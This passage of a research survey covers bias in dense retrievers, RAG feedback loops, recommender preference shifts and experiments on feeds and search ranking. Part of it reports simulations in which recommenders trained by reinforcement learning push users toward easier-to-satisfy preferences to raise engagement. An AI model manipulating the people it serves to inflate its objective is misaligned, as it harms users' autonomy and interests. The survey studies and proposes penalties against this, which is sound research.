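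log [P(m | positive) ÷ P(m | negative)] + log [P(a | m, positive) ÷ P(a | m, negative)]

The second part disappears only if the surface features are equally common among positives and negatives with the same meaning. Suppose 60% of the positives are fluent and 40% of the negatives with the same meaning are. A fluent passage then gains log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and a clumsy one loses 0.41. This gap of 0.81 can determine which of two passages ranks higher when both answer the question equally well.

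The proof shows that such a feature can affect the score, but not that any particular feature does. Real embedders also only approximate the ideal score.

### The discovery of source bias

Sunhao Dai and colleagues (2024) had the language model Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing the meaning, then put both versions in one corpus. Neural retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher, which the team called source bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the main result with four retrievers. One of them, ANCE, ranked the machine version of a relevant passage first for 24.7% of the scientific claims in the SciFact dataset, and the human version first for 15.3%.

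Their summary measure, relative Δ, is the human score minus the machine score, as a percentage of the average of the two. A negative value means that machine text ranks higher. Relative Δ was −47.0 for ANCE on SciFact, and it was negative for all four retrievers on both datasets they tried.

### The case for perplexity

*Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposed that retrievers score text higher for being predictable. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Machine-generated text usually has low perplexity because language models write by picking likely words.

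To test this, the team had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Rewrites made at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and ANCE scored them higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

They also estimated the causal effect of perplexity on the scores that six retrievers gave documents in the three datasets, using a statistical method that compares human and machine versions of relevant documents. Lower perplexity significantly raised the score in 10 of the 18 pairings of retriever and dataset. On the SCIDOCS dataset, the effect was significant for only one retriever.

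This method assumes that the source of a text affects its score only through perplexity. With two sources, the estimated effect of perplexity is the gap in scores divided by the gap in perplexity. Any other difference between human and machine text that affects the score will therefore look like an effect of perplexity.

Many retrievers start out as language models trained to fill in missing words. Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, under certain assumptions, a change to a document's vector that makes its words easier to predict raises its relevance score. If so, source bias comes from the language model on which the retriever is built. The bias would have existed before machine-written text became common, although it would have been hard to notice.

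The assumptions are strict. The vectors of a query and a relevant document must point in exactly the same direction, and training for retrieval must not disturb the link between the encoder and its original word-predicting layer.

### The case for the labels

The four retrievers in Xion and Nejdl's reproduction had all trained on MS MARCO, so those results can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the underlying language model. Xion and Nejdl therefore compared retrievers before and after that training. After its first stage of training, which uses no relevance labels, Contriever favored human text on SciFact, with a relative Δ of +19.9. After training on MS MARCO, its relative Δ was −25.5. On NQ320K, a dataset of Google queries, its relative Δ fell from +17.7 to −22.6.

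The other models are weaker evidence. After MS MARCO training, three of the four models favored machine text on both datasets, and the fourth did so only on SciFact. But the training also seriously damaged two of them, both variants of the AugTriever retriever. Their scores for finding the human version on SciFact fell from above 20 to 3.0. The Contriever comparison doesn't have this problem because it uses a published model that still retrieves well.

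Huang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Their measure, ΔNDSR@5, is based on whether humans or machines wrote the top five passages. The passage at position i has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), so first place counts most. ΔNDSR@5 is the human share of the total weight minus the machine share, and runs from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human). If machine passages take the first two places and human passages the next three, the human share is 0.447 and the machine share is 0.553, so ΔNDSR@5 is about −0.11.

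The five retrievers trained on relevance labels favored machine-written text on every dataset, by about 0.1 on average. The other eight, which were general-purpose embedders or trained without labels, had mixed results. One of them, SimCSE, favored human-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

The team then trained three of the label-free retrievers on MS MARCO. On the MS MARCO test set, Contriever moved from +0.280 to +0.012, which nearly eliminated its preference for human text. Across the three retrievers and 14 datasets, 34 of the 42 results moved towards machine text, and 38 ended up below zero, meaning the retriever preferred machine text. Contriever moved the other way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, going from −0.273 to −0.004.

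Length could have explained these results, because the machine versions were mostly shorter and retrievers tend to favor short text. Huang and colleagues generated new machine versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the human originals. The five label-trained retrievers still favored machine text in 64 of 70 cases, but often by much less. For example, the retriever TAS-B's preference on MS MARCO shrank from −0.121 to −0.042. A different language model wrote the longer versions, so the change may not be due to length alone.

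### What the labels have in common with machine text

Huang and colleagues found that labeled positives in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Machine rewrites also have lower perplexity than the human originals, by a slightly larger margin. Both the positives and the rewrites use somewhat rarer words. The positives probably differ because they tend to be polished passages that read like answers, while the negatives come from a broader and messier pool.

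The same overlap appears inside the embedder. Huang and colleagues subtracted the vector of a negative passage from the vector of the matching positive one, then averaged the differences over many queries to get a direction from irrelevant to relevant. They did the same with human passages and their machine rewrites. On most datasets, the two directions agreed more than unrelated directions would, and the agreement disappeared when they randomly swapped the human and machine labels. The agreement holds only on average, since some rewrites move a passage's vector the opposite way.

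The most convincing experiment changes only the negatives, drawing them from the same pool as the positives. If the mismatch between positives and negatives causes source bias, this change should weaken it.

| Negatives used in training | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Retrieval quality (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Other queries' positives, from the same batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Same-batch positives plus one hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
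| One hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| One hard negative, chosen from other queries' positives | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The last row is the most important. BM25 still picked a passage that resembled the query, but only from passages labeled relevant to other questions, and the bias was as low as with same-batch negatives. The bias therefore seems to arise because negatives normally come from a different kind of text than the positives, rather than because they are hard.

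The two studies found opposite preferences in retrievers trained on Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries from which NQ320K comes. Huang and colleagues tested a version of the Karpukhin retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and it favored machine text on all 14 datasets, averaging −0.263. When Xion and Nejdl trained four models on NQ320K, all four favored human text, and Contriever reached +96.4. This may be because Xion and Nejdl trained and tested on the same collection, so their models could have seen many of the human passages as positives during training, but none of the machine versions.

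### How much does perplexity explain?

Xion and Nejdl tested the perplexity explanation on pairs of human and machine passages with the same meaning. They checked whether the retriever gave a higher relevance score to the version it found more predictable, measuring predictability by reattaching a word-predicting layer to its encoder. If perplexity drove the scores, the more predictable version should score higher in well over half the pairs. On SciFact, it did so in 42.2% of pairs with the original Contriever and 46.1% after MS MARCO training. The trained model favored machine text overall, but it tended to score the less predictable version higher.

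A weakness of the test is that its word-predicting layer came from the language model BERT and may not fit an encoder that training has since changed. Wang and colleagues had also found that Contriever was an exception when they compared retrievers' word prediction with their ranking quality.

Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate language model and found that it correlated only weakly with the scores of label-trained retrievers. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.021 to −0.033, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

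That figure is compatible with the −0.8 in the temperature experiment, which compared averages for rewrites of the same documents and so held their subject matter constant. Subject matter accounts for most of the variation in ordinary scores. A small effect can still determine which of two near-identical passages ranks higher.

The studies disagree about the role of perplexity. Wang and colleagues treat it as the cause of source bias, while Xion and Nejdl find that it doesn't predict which version a retriever prefers. Huang and colleagues treat it as one sign of a broader difference between positives and negatives. The account from Huang and colleagues fits the evidence best, because changing the negatives changed the bias while the type of underlying language model stayed the same. They describe labels as a plausible contributor to the bias, but not the only cause.

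### Reducing source bias

Changing the negatives requires retraining, and the table shows a small cost in retrieval quality. Huang and colleagues also tried a correction that works on a finished retriever. They averaged the shift from human to machine text over 1,100 pairs of passages from other datasets, which gave a direction n of length 1. They then removed that direction from every passage vector v:

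v′ = v − (v · n) n

Averaged over the 14 datasets, the correction left 13% of the original bias in ANCE but 68% in another retriever, DRAGON. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases on text from a different language model. Huang and colleagues did not measure retrieval quality, so it is unclear whether the correction makes retrieval worse.

Wang and colleagues had proposed subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity from each score. Their method needs only 128 training examples and usually lowers ranking quality by less than two points, but it can overcorrect. On one dataset, it moved ANCE's relative Δ from −21 to +35, replacing a bias towards machine text with a larger one towards human text. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods directly and found that Wang's left 64.5% of the bias, while removing the direction left 51.2%.

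### Short, early, literal and repeated text

Retrievers also respond to features unrelated to who wrote a passage. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that both answer a factual question but differ in one respect.

| Bias | Document that tends to score higher | Document that tends to score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | One sentence containing the answer | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
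| Position | The answer at the start | The answer at the end |
| Literal match | A name spelled as in the query ("Seyhun") | Another form of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Repetition | The answer plus two sentences that name the subject | The answer plus two sentences that do not |

Labels are probably only part of the cause. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that brevity bias arises because an embedder compresses a whole passage into one vector, so unrelated sentences dilute the one that answers the question. They also cite earlier work in which position bias appeared before training on labels and got worse with training on MS MARCO.

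The biases are most harmful in combination. Fayyaz and colleagues tested eight retrievers on pairs of documents. In each pair, a short document kept repeating the subject's name but lacked the answer, while a longer one had the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. The retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time. The documents were deliberately extreme, so failures on ordinary web pages should be less common. When the researchers added a false answer to the short document and gave it to GPT-4o, the model did worse than with no document.

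On a disputed question, these biases could favor a press release that opens with its conclusion over a long report that doesn't present its findings until page ten. If one side publishes more press releases and the other more reports, the retrieved set would lean towards the first side. This is a guess based on tests with factual questions. Whether an embedder has a political slant is a separate question.

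Many systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before searching. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested how five ways of doing this affected bias in six retrievers. Simple rewriting looked best, reducing the average t-statistic, their measure of bias, by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02.

However, a t-statistic is an average difference divided by its standard error, so it also falls when scores become noisier. Goyal and colleagues conclude that this is largely what happened. After rewriting, the scores depended more on where the answer appeared and how often the query's words were repeated. Rewriting hardly helped when the biases were combined. The three retrievers they report chose the right document 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of the time before rewriting, and 0.0%, 0.8% and 3.6% after.

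HyDE did better on the combined test. In this method, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches with that passage's vector. One retriever, CoCoDR, rose from 2.0% to 20.0%, but the other two reached only 2.8% and 4.0%. The best result, 26%, required training the language model on the article behind each test pair, which a normal search system couldn't do. HyDE also nearly doubled CoCoDR's average t-statistic on the individual biases, so an operator would have to test each combination of method and retriever.

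### When machine text fills the corpus

Source bias could reinforce itself. If retrievers rank machine-generated text higher, models will base more of their answers on it. People may then publish articles based on those answers, which adds more machine text to the corpus.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-round simulation. Five language models answered questions from four datasets, and the researchers added the answers to the corpus before the next round. At first, the added answers mostly improved retrieval. On one set of trivia questions, the share for which BM25's top five results included a correct answer rose from 62.5% to 82.0%.

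Retrieval got worse after the first round, with top-five retrieval accuracy falling by an average of 21.4% on one dataset and 19.4% on another by the last round. The accuracy of the models' final answers held roughly steady, so checking only the answers would have missed the decline. Chen and colleagues report that machine text consistently outranked human text and gradually pushed it out of the results. The main simulation kept the retrievers and language models fixed and added only machine text.

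In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer a question ten times from real web pages, turned one or more of the answers into articles, and put those articles among the sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the answers collapsed, meaning that the model gave essentially the same response every time. The answers did not collapse in control runs without such articles.

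One of Druck and Smith's questions was who the best Twitch streamers are. At first, GPT-5.2 named some streamers in every answer and others in only a few. After five rounds, it named the same streamers every time. One who had appeared in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was gone. When they ran the simulation nine times, the remaining streamers differed each time, so the collapse narrowed the answers without consistently favoring any streamer.

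The retriever causes only part of this. In two of the three designs, the researchers placed the new articles directly in the model's context, replacing either all the original sources or one per round. Those designs test how the model uses its own text when that text is already in context. Druck and Smith found that models cited their own articles more often than other sources, even after controlling for quality. Only the third design made the new articles compete with the original pages in a search.

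Retraining could add a second feedback loop, because future retrievers may learn from a corpus that contains more machine text. Xion and Nejdl found that Contriever had a relative Δ of +96.4 after training on the human-written version of NQ320K and −49.7 after training on the machine-written version, where a negative value means the model favors machine text. Most of their other models also favored machine text after such training, although one AugTriever variant still favored human text on NQ320K.

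How quickly this could happen on the web is uncertain. Live search systems already cite some machine-written pages, but people keep publishing new work. Druck and Smith left new human writing out of their simulations because it would have added too many free parameters, so it is not known how much would prevent a collapse.

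## Rankers trained on how readers react

The relevance labels that train an ordinary embedder stay the same however the embedder ranks. A ranker trained on clicks or viewing time, by contrast, learns from people its earlier rankings have influenced. Its score can rise because it serves readers better or because it ends up with readers who are easier to satisfy. Some retrievers learn similarly from a language model's reactions.

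### Getting easier readers

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The term means a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own output.

Suppose a news site judges its ranker by how often it predicts the next click. Half of the readers have narrow tastes, and the ranker predicts 90% of their clicks correctly. The other half have broad tastes, and it predicts 60% of theirs, so overall accuracy is 75%. If the second half get bored and leave, accuracy rises to 90%, although the ranker is no better at predicting anyone's clicks.

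Readers who stay can also change. If seeing a topic repeatedly makes people more interested in it, a ranker that keeps showing one topic will make their clicks easier to predict. Neither kind of shift has to be harmful. For example, a collision warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

A ranker doesn't necessarily learn to exploit such shifts, even when doing so would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" if the training method would teach a system to act on it, given enough capacity and data, and "hidden" if it would not. So two rankers with the same objective may behave differently if their training methods differ.

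### How training can reveal the incentive

One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, training has taught it to improve its own future inputs, even though the objective was supposed to rule that out.

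Ordinary training almost always produced defection. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating. Each learner still updated only on the current round, but the copying step favored learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

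The incentive can affect behavior even without a population. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it gave future rewards no weight. A learner that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates therefore understate what it would gain by defecting.

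Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called "context swapping", which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that each learner leaves a copy before it can benefit from its earlier moves there. This reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in most versions of the game, but it did not work in their other simulation, a simple news recommender.

In that simulation, showing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users become more or less loyal depending on how much they like the top article. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how strong they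 are among real readers.

A company could reveal the same incentive by choosing between rankers manually. If its engineers ran several rankers on separate groups of users for months and kept the one whose users clicked most, they might choose a ranker that had made its users more predictable, even if it was trained only on the next click.

### Preference shifts in simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict such changes before a company deploys a recommender. Their model of a user works much like an embedder's scoring formula. The user's preferences at time t are a vector u_t, each item is a vector x, and the value of an item to the user is the inner product u_t · x. The user sees a short list and picks an item with a probability proportional to

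(share of the list taken up by the item) × e^(β × value)

where a higher β means that the user picks high-value items more consistently. After each choice, the user's preferences may move towards ones that the recommender seems likely to satisfy.

In the experiment, preferences are directions on a circle, and all users start near 130°. The researchers made users more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from users there. They trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that can maximize total reward over many steps. The second recommender pushed users into a narrow range of preferences, far from where they had started. The first had the same effect, but it was much weaker.

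To flag suspicious shifts, Carroll and colleagues evaluated users' choices against two other sets of preferences. The first is the users' initial preferences. The second is the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which the paper calls "natural" preferences.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
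|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon recommender. But the items users ended up choosing had about zero value when measured by their initial preferences.

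The proposed penalty adds the two other values to the objective, which becomes

u_t · x_t + ν₁ (u_0 · x_t) + ν₂ (u_t^random · x_t)

summed over time. Here u_0 is the user's initial preferences, u_t^random is the "natural" ones, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. With equal weights on all three terms, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, though it fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

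A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the team trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices. They then trained recommenders on the network's imitation users. The penalty still worked when they tested these recommenders on the original simulated users. The network was less accurate at evaluating the recommender without a penalty. Its estimate for the sum of the three values was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, but it still correctly ranked that recommender below the one with the penalty.

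All of this happened in simulation, and the researchers chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The baseline is also debatable, because a recommender that shows random items isn't neutral. It passes on whatever lean the corpus has. The penalty could also discourage a recommender from showing good evidence that changes someone's mind. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing an incentive to change people over adding an incentive to keep them as they are.

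Both papers model what people want to click on. A change in what people believe would be a further step.

### Short and long horizons in practice

Three Google researchers, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that most deployed recommenders of any importance optimize for the short term. For example, the ranking code that the social network X (formerly Twitter) published in 2023 scored a post by adding up the predicted probabilities that the user would like it, reply to it and so on, with a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Some companies also use reinforcement learning, which Carroll and colleagues report has significantly improved performance in real products. They name YouTube and Meta among the leaders. Neither paper covers the rankers behind AI search.

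The two groups disagree about how far ahead recommenders should plan. Boutilier and colleagues want a longer horizon, because short-term optimization ignores how today's recommendations affect users and creators later. Carroll and colleagues worry that a system that plans ahead will have an incentive to manipulate its users. Both can be right, since a long horizon helps users if the objective measures what they value and can hurt them if it measures only engagement. A short horizon removes much of the incentive to manipulate but doesn't prevent preference shifts, as the short-horizon recommender in the simulation showed.

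Users might also train the ranker by ignoring what they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025) worked out how much foresight this takes in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In the model, a person decides rationally whether to open an item but can't control how long they then spend on it. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. The algorithm maximizes viewing time, so it will recommend the tempting video unless the person opens it less than 40% of the time. Opening it that rarely means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

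Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who plan further ahead than this horizon can steer the algorithm, and the algorithm steers the rest. A signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click to show disinterest, can shorten the horizon considerably. The result is theoretical and assumes the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves.

### When the reader is a language model

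A retriever can also learn from the model that reads its documents. Lewis and colleagues trained the original RAG system this way in 2020. For a question q with a reference answer y, the system's probability of giving that answer is

P(y | q) = sum over retrieved documents d of P(d | q) × P(y | q, d)

The first factor comes from the retriever's scores, through a softmax, and the second from the language model. Training minimizes −log P(y | q). Each document's score then moves in proportion to

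P(d | q, y) − P(d | q)

where P(d | q, y) is the share of the total P(y | q) that comes from document d. A document moves up if it makes the reference answer more likely than the retrieved documents do on average. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Document | Retriever's probability | Model's probability of the reference answer | Share of the total | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
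| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.13 |

Document A initially ranked first, but B helped the model more, so training moves B up and the other two down. This training doesn't require anyone to label documents as relevant.

Later systems keep the language model fixed and train only the selection. In *REPLUG* (2023), Shi, Min and colleagues trained a retriever to favor documents in proportion to how much each one helped a fixed model predict the correct text. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, used reinforcement learning to train a search model that writes queries and picks documents for a separate, fixed model to read. Its reward was

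accuracy with the chosen documents − accuracy with ordinary retrieval

The search model needed only 2,400 training examples to outperform systems trained on more than 70 times as many.

This kind of training can correct some of the preferences that fixed labels teach. It favors passages that make the reference answer more probable, so a clumsy passage with the right fact will move up, while a polished one that only resembles an answer usually won't.

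This training could also entrench other preferences. If the reference answer to "Should high schools start later in the morning?" is "yes", the retriever learns to rank the attendance report above the report on bus costs, although both are accurate. The retriever also adapts to the model's weaknesses. If the model gives too much weight to confident text, confident documents that support the reference answer will score higher than cautious ones. On questions the model can answer without help, the reference answer is about equally probable whichever document is supplied, so the retriever learns almost nothing.

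These are inferences from the objective. The *s3* results measure accuracy on questions with reference answers, so they can't show a slant on disputed questions. Using an AI judge's verdict as the reward risks passing on the judge's preferences, as it does with compact rerankers.

Auto-induced shift is less of a concern with a fixed model. Reading a document doesn't change the model's parameters, so the retriever can't make the model respond more favorably to later selections. This becomes possible if engineers train the two together, as Lewis and colleagues did, because the model then learns to rely on the kinds of documents the retriever supplies.

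### Does search order change opinions?

Experiments on people offer the most direct evidence that ranking can affect conclusions. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about the candidates, used a mock search engine, and stated their preferences before and after searching. Everyone could open the same real web pages, but some saw pages favoring one candidate at the top.

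Biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and many participants showed no awareness of the bias. The percentage is the increase in the number of people supporting the favored candidate, so if 50 out of 100 supported that candidate at first, a 20% shift would raise the number to 60.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), which reports three experiments with a total of 3,600 people in 39 countries. The shift was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in one of the original experiments. A warning about the bias reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning to 13.8%. The shift disappeared only when the results alternated between the candidates.

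These effects are large partly because of the setting. Most of the American participants were judging candidates in an Australian election, which they knew little about, and they had no other source of information during the session. Someone who has followed an election at home for months has already heard much of the evidence.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) found no such effect in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They preregistered an experiment on five debated topics and recruited people with mild opinions. The search results were balanced overall, but the researchers varied how strongly the ranking favored one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount at every level of ranking bias. In an unplanned analysis, people tended to move towards the majority view among the results they examined.

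The two lines of work can be reconciled if the order of results matters mainly because it affects which ones people read. A biased ranking gives one-sided evidence to someone who opens only the first few pages, but not to someone who reads results from both sides. If so, the experiments on search order largely measure the effect of selection.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Social media feeds provide evidence from people's ordinary lives over weeks or months. Much of it concerns affective polarization, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other. Researchers often measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

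*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of several large experiments that academics and Meta ran together during the 2020 US election. The researchers replaced the ranking algorithm in participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds with one that showed the newest posts first. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. On both, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. After three months, the change had not significantly affected polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

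Another of these experiments tested the idea of echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut 23,377 Facebook users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had specified in advance. Experiments that removed reshared posts or political ads also had null results.

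Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not reveal the effects of first switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% of these users had already been using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effects of switching in both directions.

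| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The null results came from the larger group (3,759 people, compared with 1,206), so a small sample doesn't explain them. Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

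Conservative posts made up 17.1% of X's algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of its chronological feed. The algorithm also reduced the share of posts from news organizations from 26.7% to 11.3% and increased the share from political activists.

People who switched the algorithm on also started following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues reconstructed what their chronological feeds would have contained afterwards, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off would not have removed those posts. This could explain why switching it off had no effect in 2023, and perhaps why it had none on Meta's platforms in 2020.

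It is also a real case of auto-induced distributional shift. The algorithm's output changed whom people followed, which changed the material available for their later feeds. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the algorithm had learned to exploit this effect.

The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm than people who had left the default setting on. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could be partly responsible.

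### Reranking a feed from outside

Researchers can now rerank a feed with a browser extension, without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this with 1,256 users of X before the 2024 US election. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of the average feed. For seven days, after three days of normal use, the extension moved such posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

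People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The first group saw 91% fewer of these posts, while the second saw only 23% more. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes hold up over time. This larger experiment tried five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months. Some rankers moved up posts that showed qualities like curiosity and compassion, and one added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

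Taken together, the rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarization, which has averaged 0.6 degrees a year. The effect moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Two of the five rankers had a significant effect on their own, and the estimates for the other three were in the same direction.

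The researchers had specified ten outcomes in advance and found significant effects on only three: polarization, time spent on the platforms, and people's experience of the platforms, which got slightly worse. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, or support for partisan violence. Even the ranker that added news didn't improve people's knowledge of the news.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform-wide change might have a larger effect. However, the sample included only people who agreed to install the extension and kept it for at least a week.

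### How the null and positive results fit together

A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, although baseline surveys reduce that number. A null result in one experiment is therefore compatible with a small effect in another, but it still counts against the idea that feeds strongly sway most people within a few months.

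The experiments also differed in what they changed. A chronological feed changes many things about what people see, and some of those changes may cancel out. In the Meta experiment, it showed Facebook users more untrustworthy content but less uncivil content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only posts that they expected to polarize people, and they found an effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues had found none on the same platform.

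The size of the effect also depends on which opinions researchers measure. Feelings about the two parties are often settled long before an experiment begins. Opinions about a new investigation or a foreign leader are easier to change, and those are the opinions that changed when people switched on X's algorithm. The largest effects came from the search experiments, where many participants had barely heard of the candidates. Selection probably affects people's conclusions most when they have little other information. People ask AI systems many questions about subjects they know little about, although none of these experiments involved an AI system.

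### What people are shown and what they choose

A person's reading can be one-sided because of the ranker, the person's own choices, or both. To separate these causes, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) recorded the results Google showed real users during the 2018 and 2020 US elections and the pages those users visited. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, they report that people visited more partisan and unreliable news than Google had shown them.

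*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion using automated accounts. Pairs of accounts watched the same videos as a real user. One account then kept copying the user, while the other followed only YouTube's recommendations. The second account usually ended up with less partisan videos than the first, especially when the user had been watching a lot of partisan content.

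These audits are evidence against the claim that search and recommendation trap people in a bubble they wouldn't have chosen. But the ranker still matters, because what people see and what they choose affect each other over time. In the X experiment, people chose to follow conservative activists after the algorithm had shown them more conservative posts. An audit that began a month later would have counted posts from those accounts as the users' own choice.

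RAG takes away much of this choice. Someone who reads only a RAG system's answer can't skip some search results, notice who published others or open one further down the list.

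## How far selected documents move a model's answers

Someone who reads only a RAG system's answer depends on how its model uses the documents it receives. A model's sensitivity is how much the slant of its answers changes for each unit of change in the slant of the retrieved documents. It is 1 if the answers shift as much as the documents do, between 0 and 1 if they shift less, and 0 if they don't shift at all.

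### One document per question

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured the slant of documents and answers on the same scale. In their political test, a conservative item counts as +1, a liberal one as −1, and an item with both leanings or neither as 0. The slant of a set is the average. A second test does the same for women (+1) and men (−1). They propose a simple relation between the parts of a RAG system:

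R_b = s · E_b + L_b + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R_b | Slant of the model's answers when it has a retrieved document |
| E_b | Slant of the top-ranked documents, averaged over all the questions |
| L_b | Slant of the model's answers when it has no document |
| s | Sensitivity |
| ε | Everything else, such as the quality or relevance of the documents |

E_b includes any slant in the corpus, because an embedder can only retrieve what is there.

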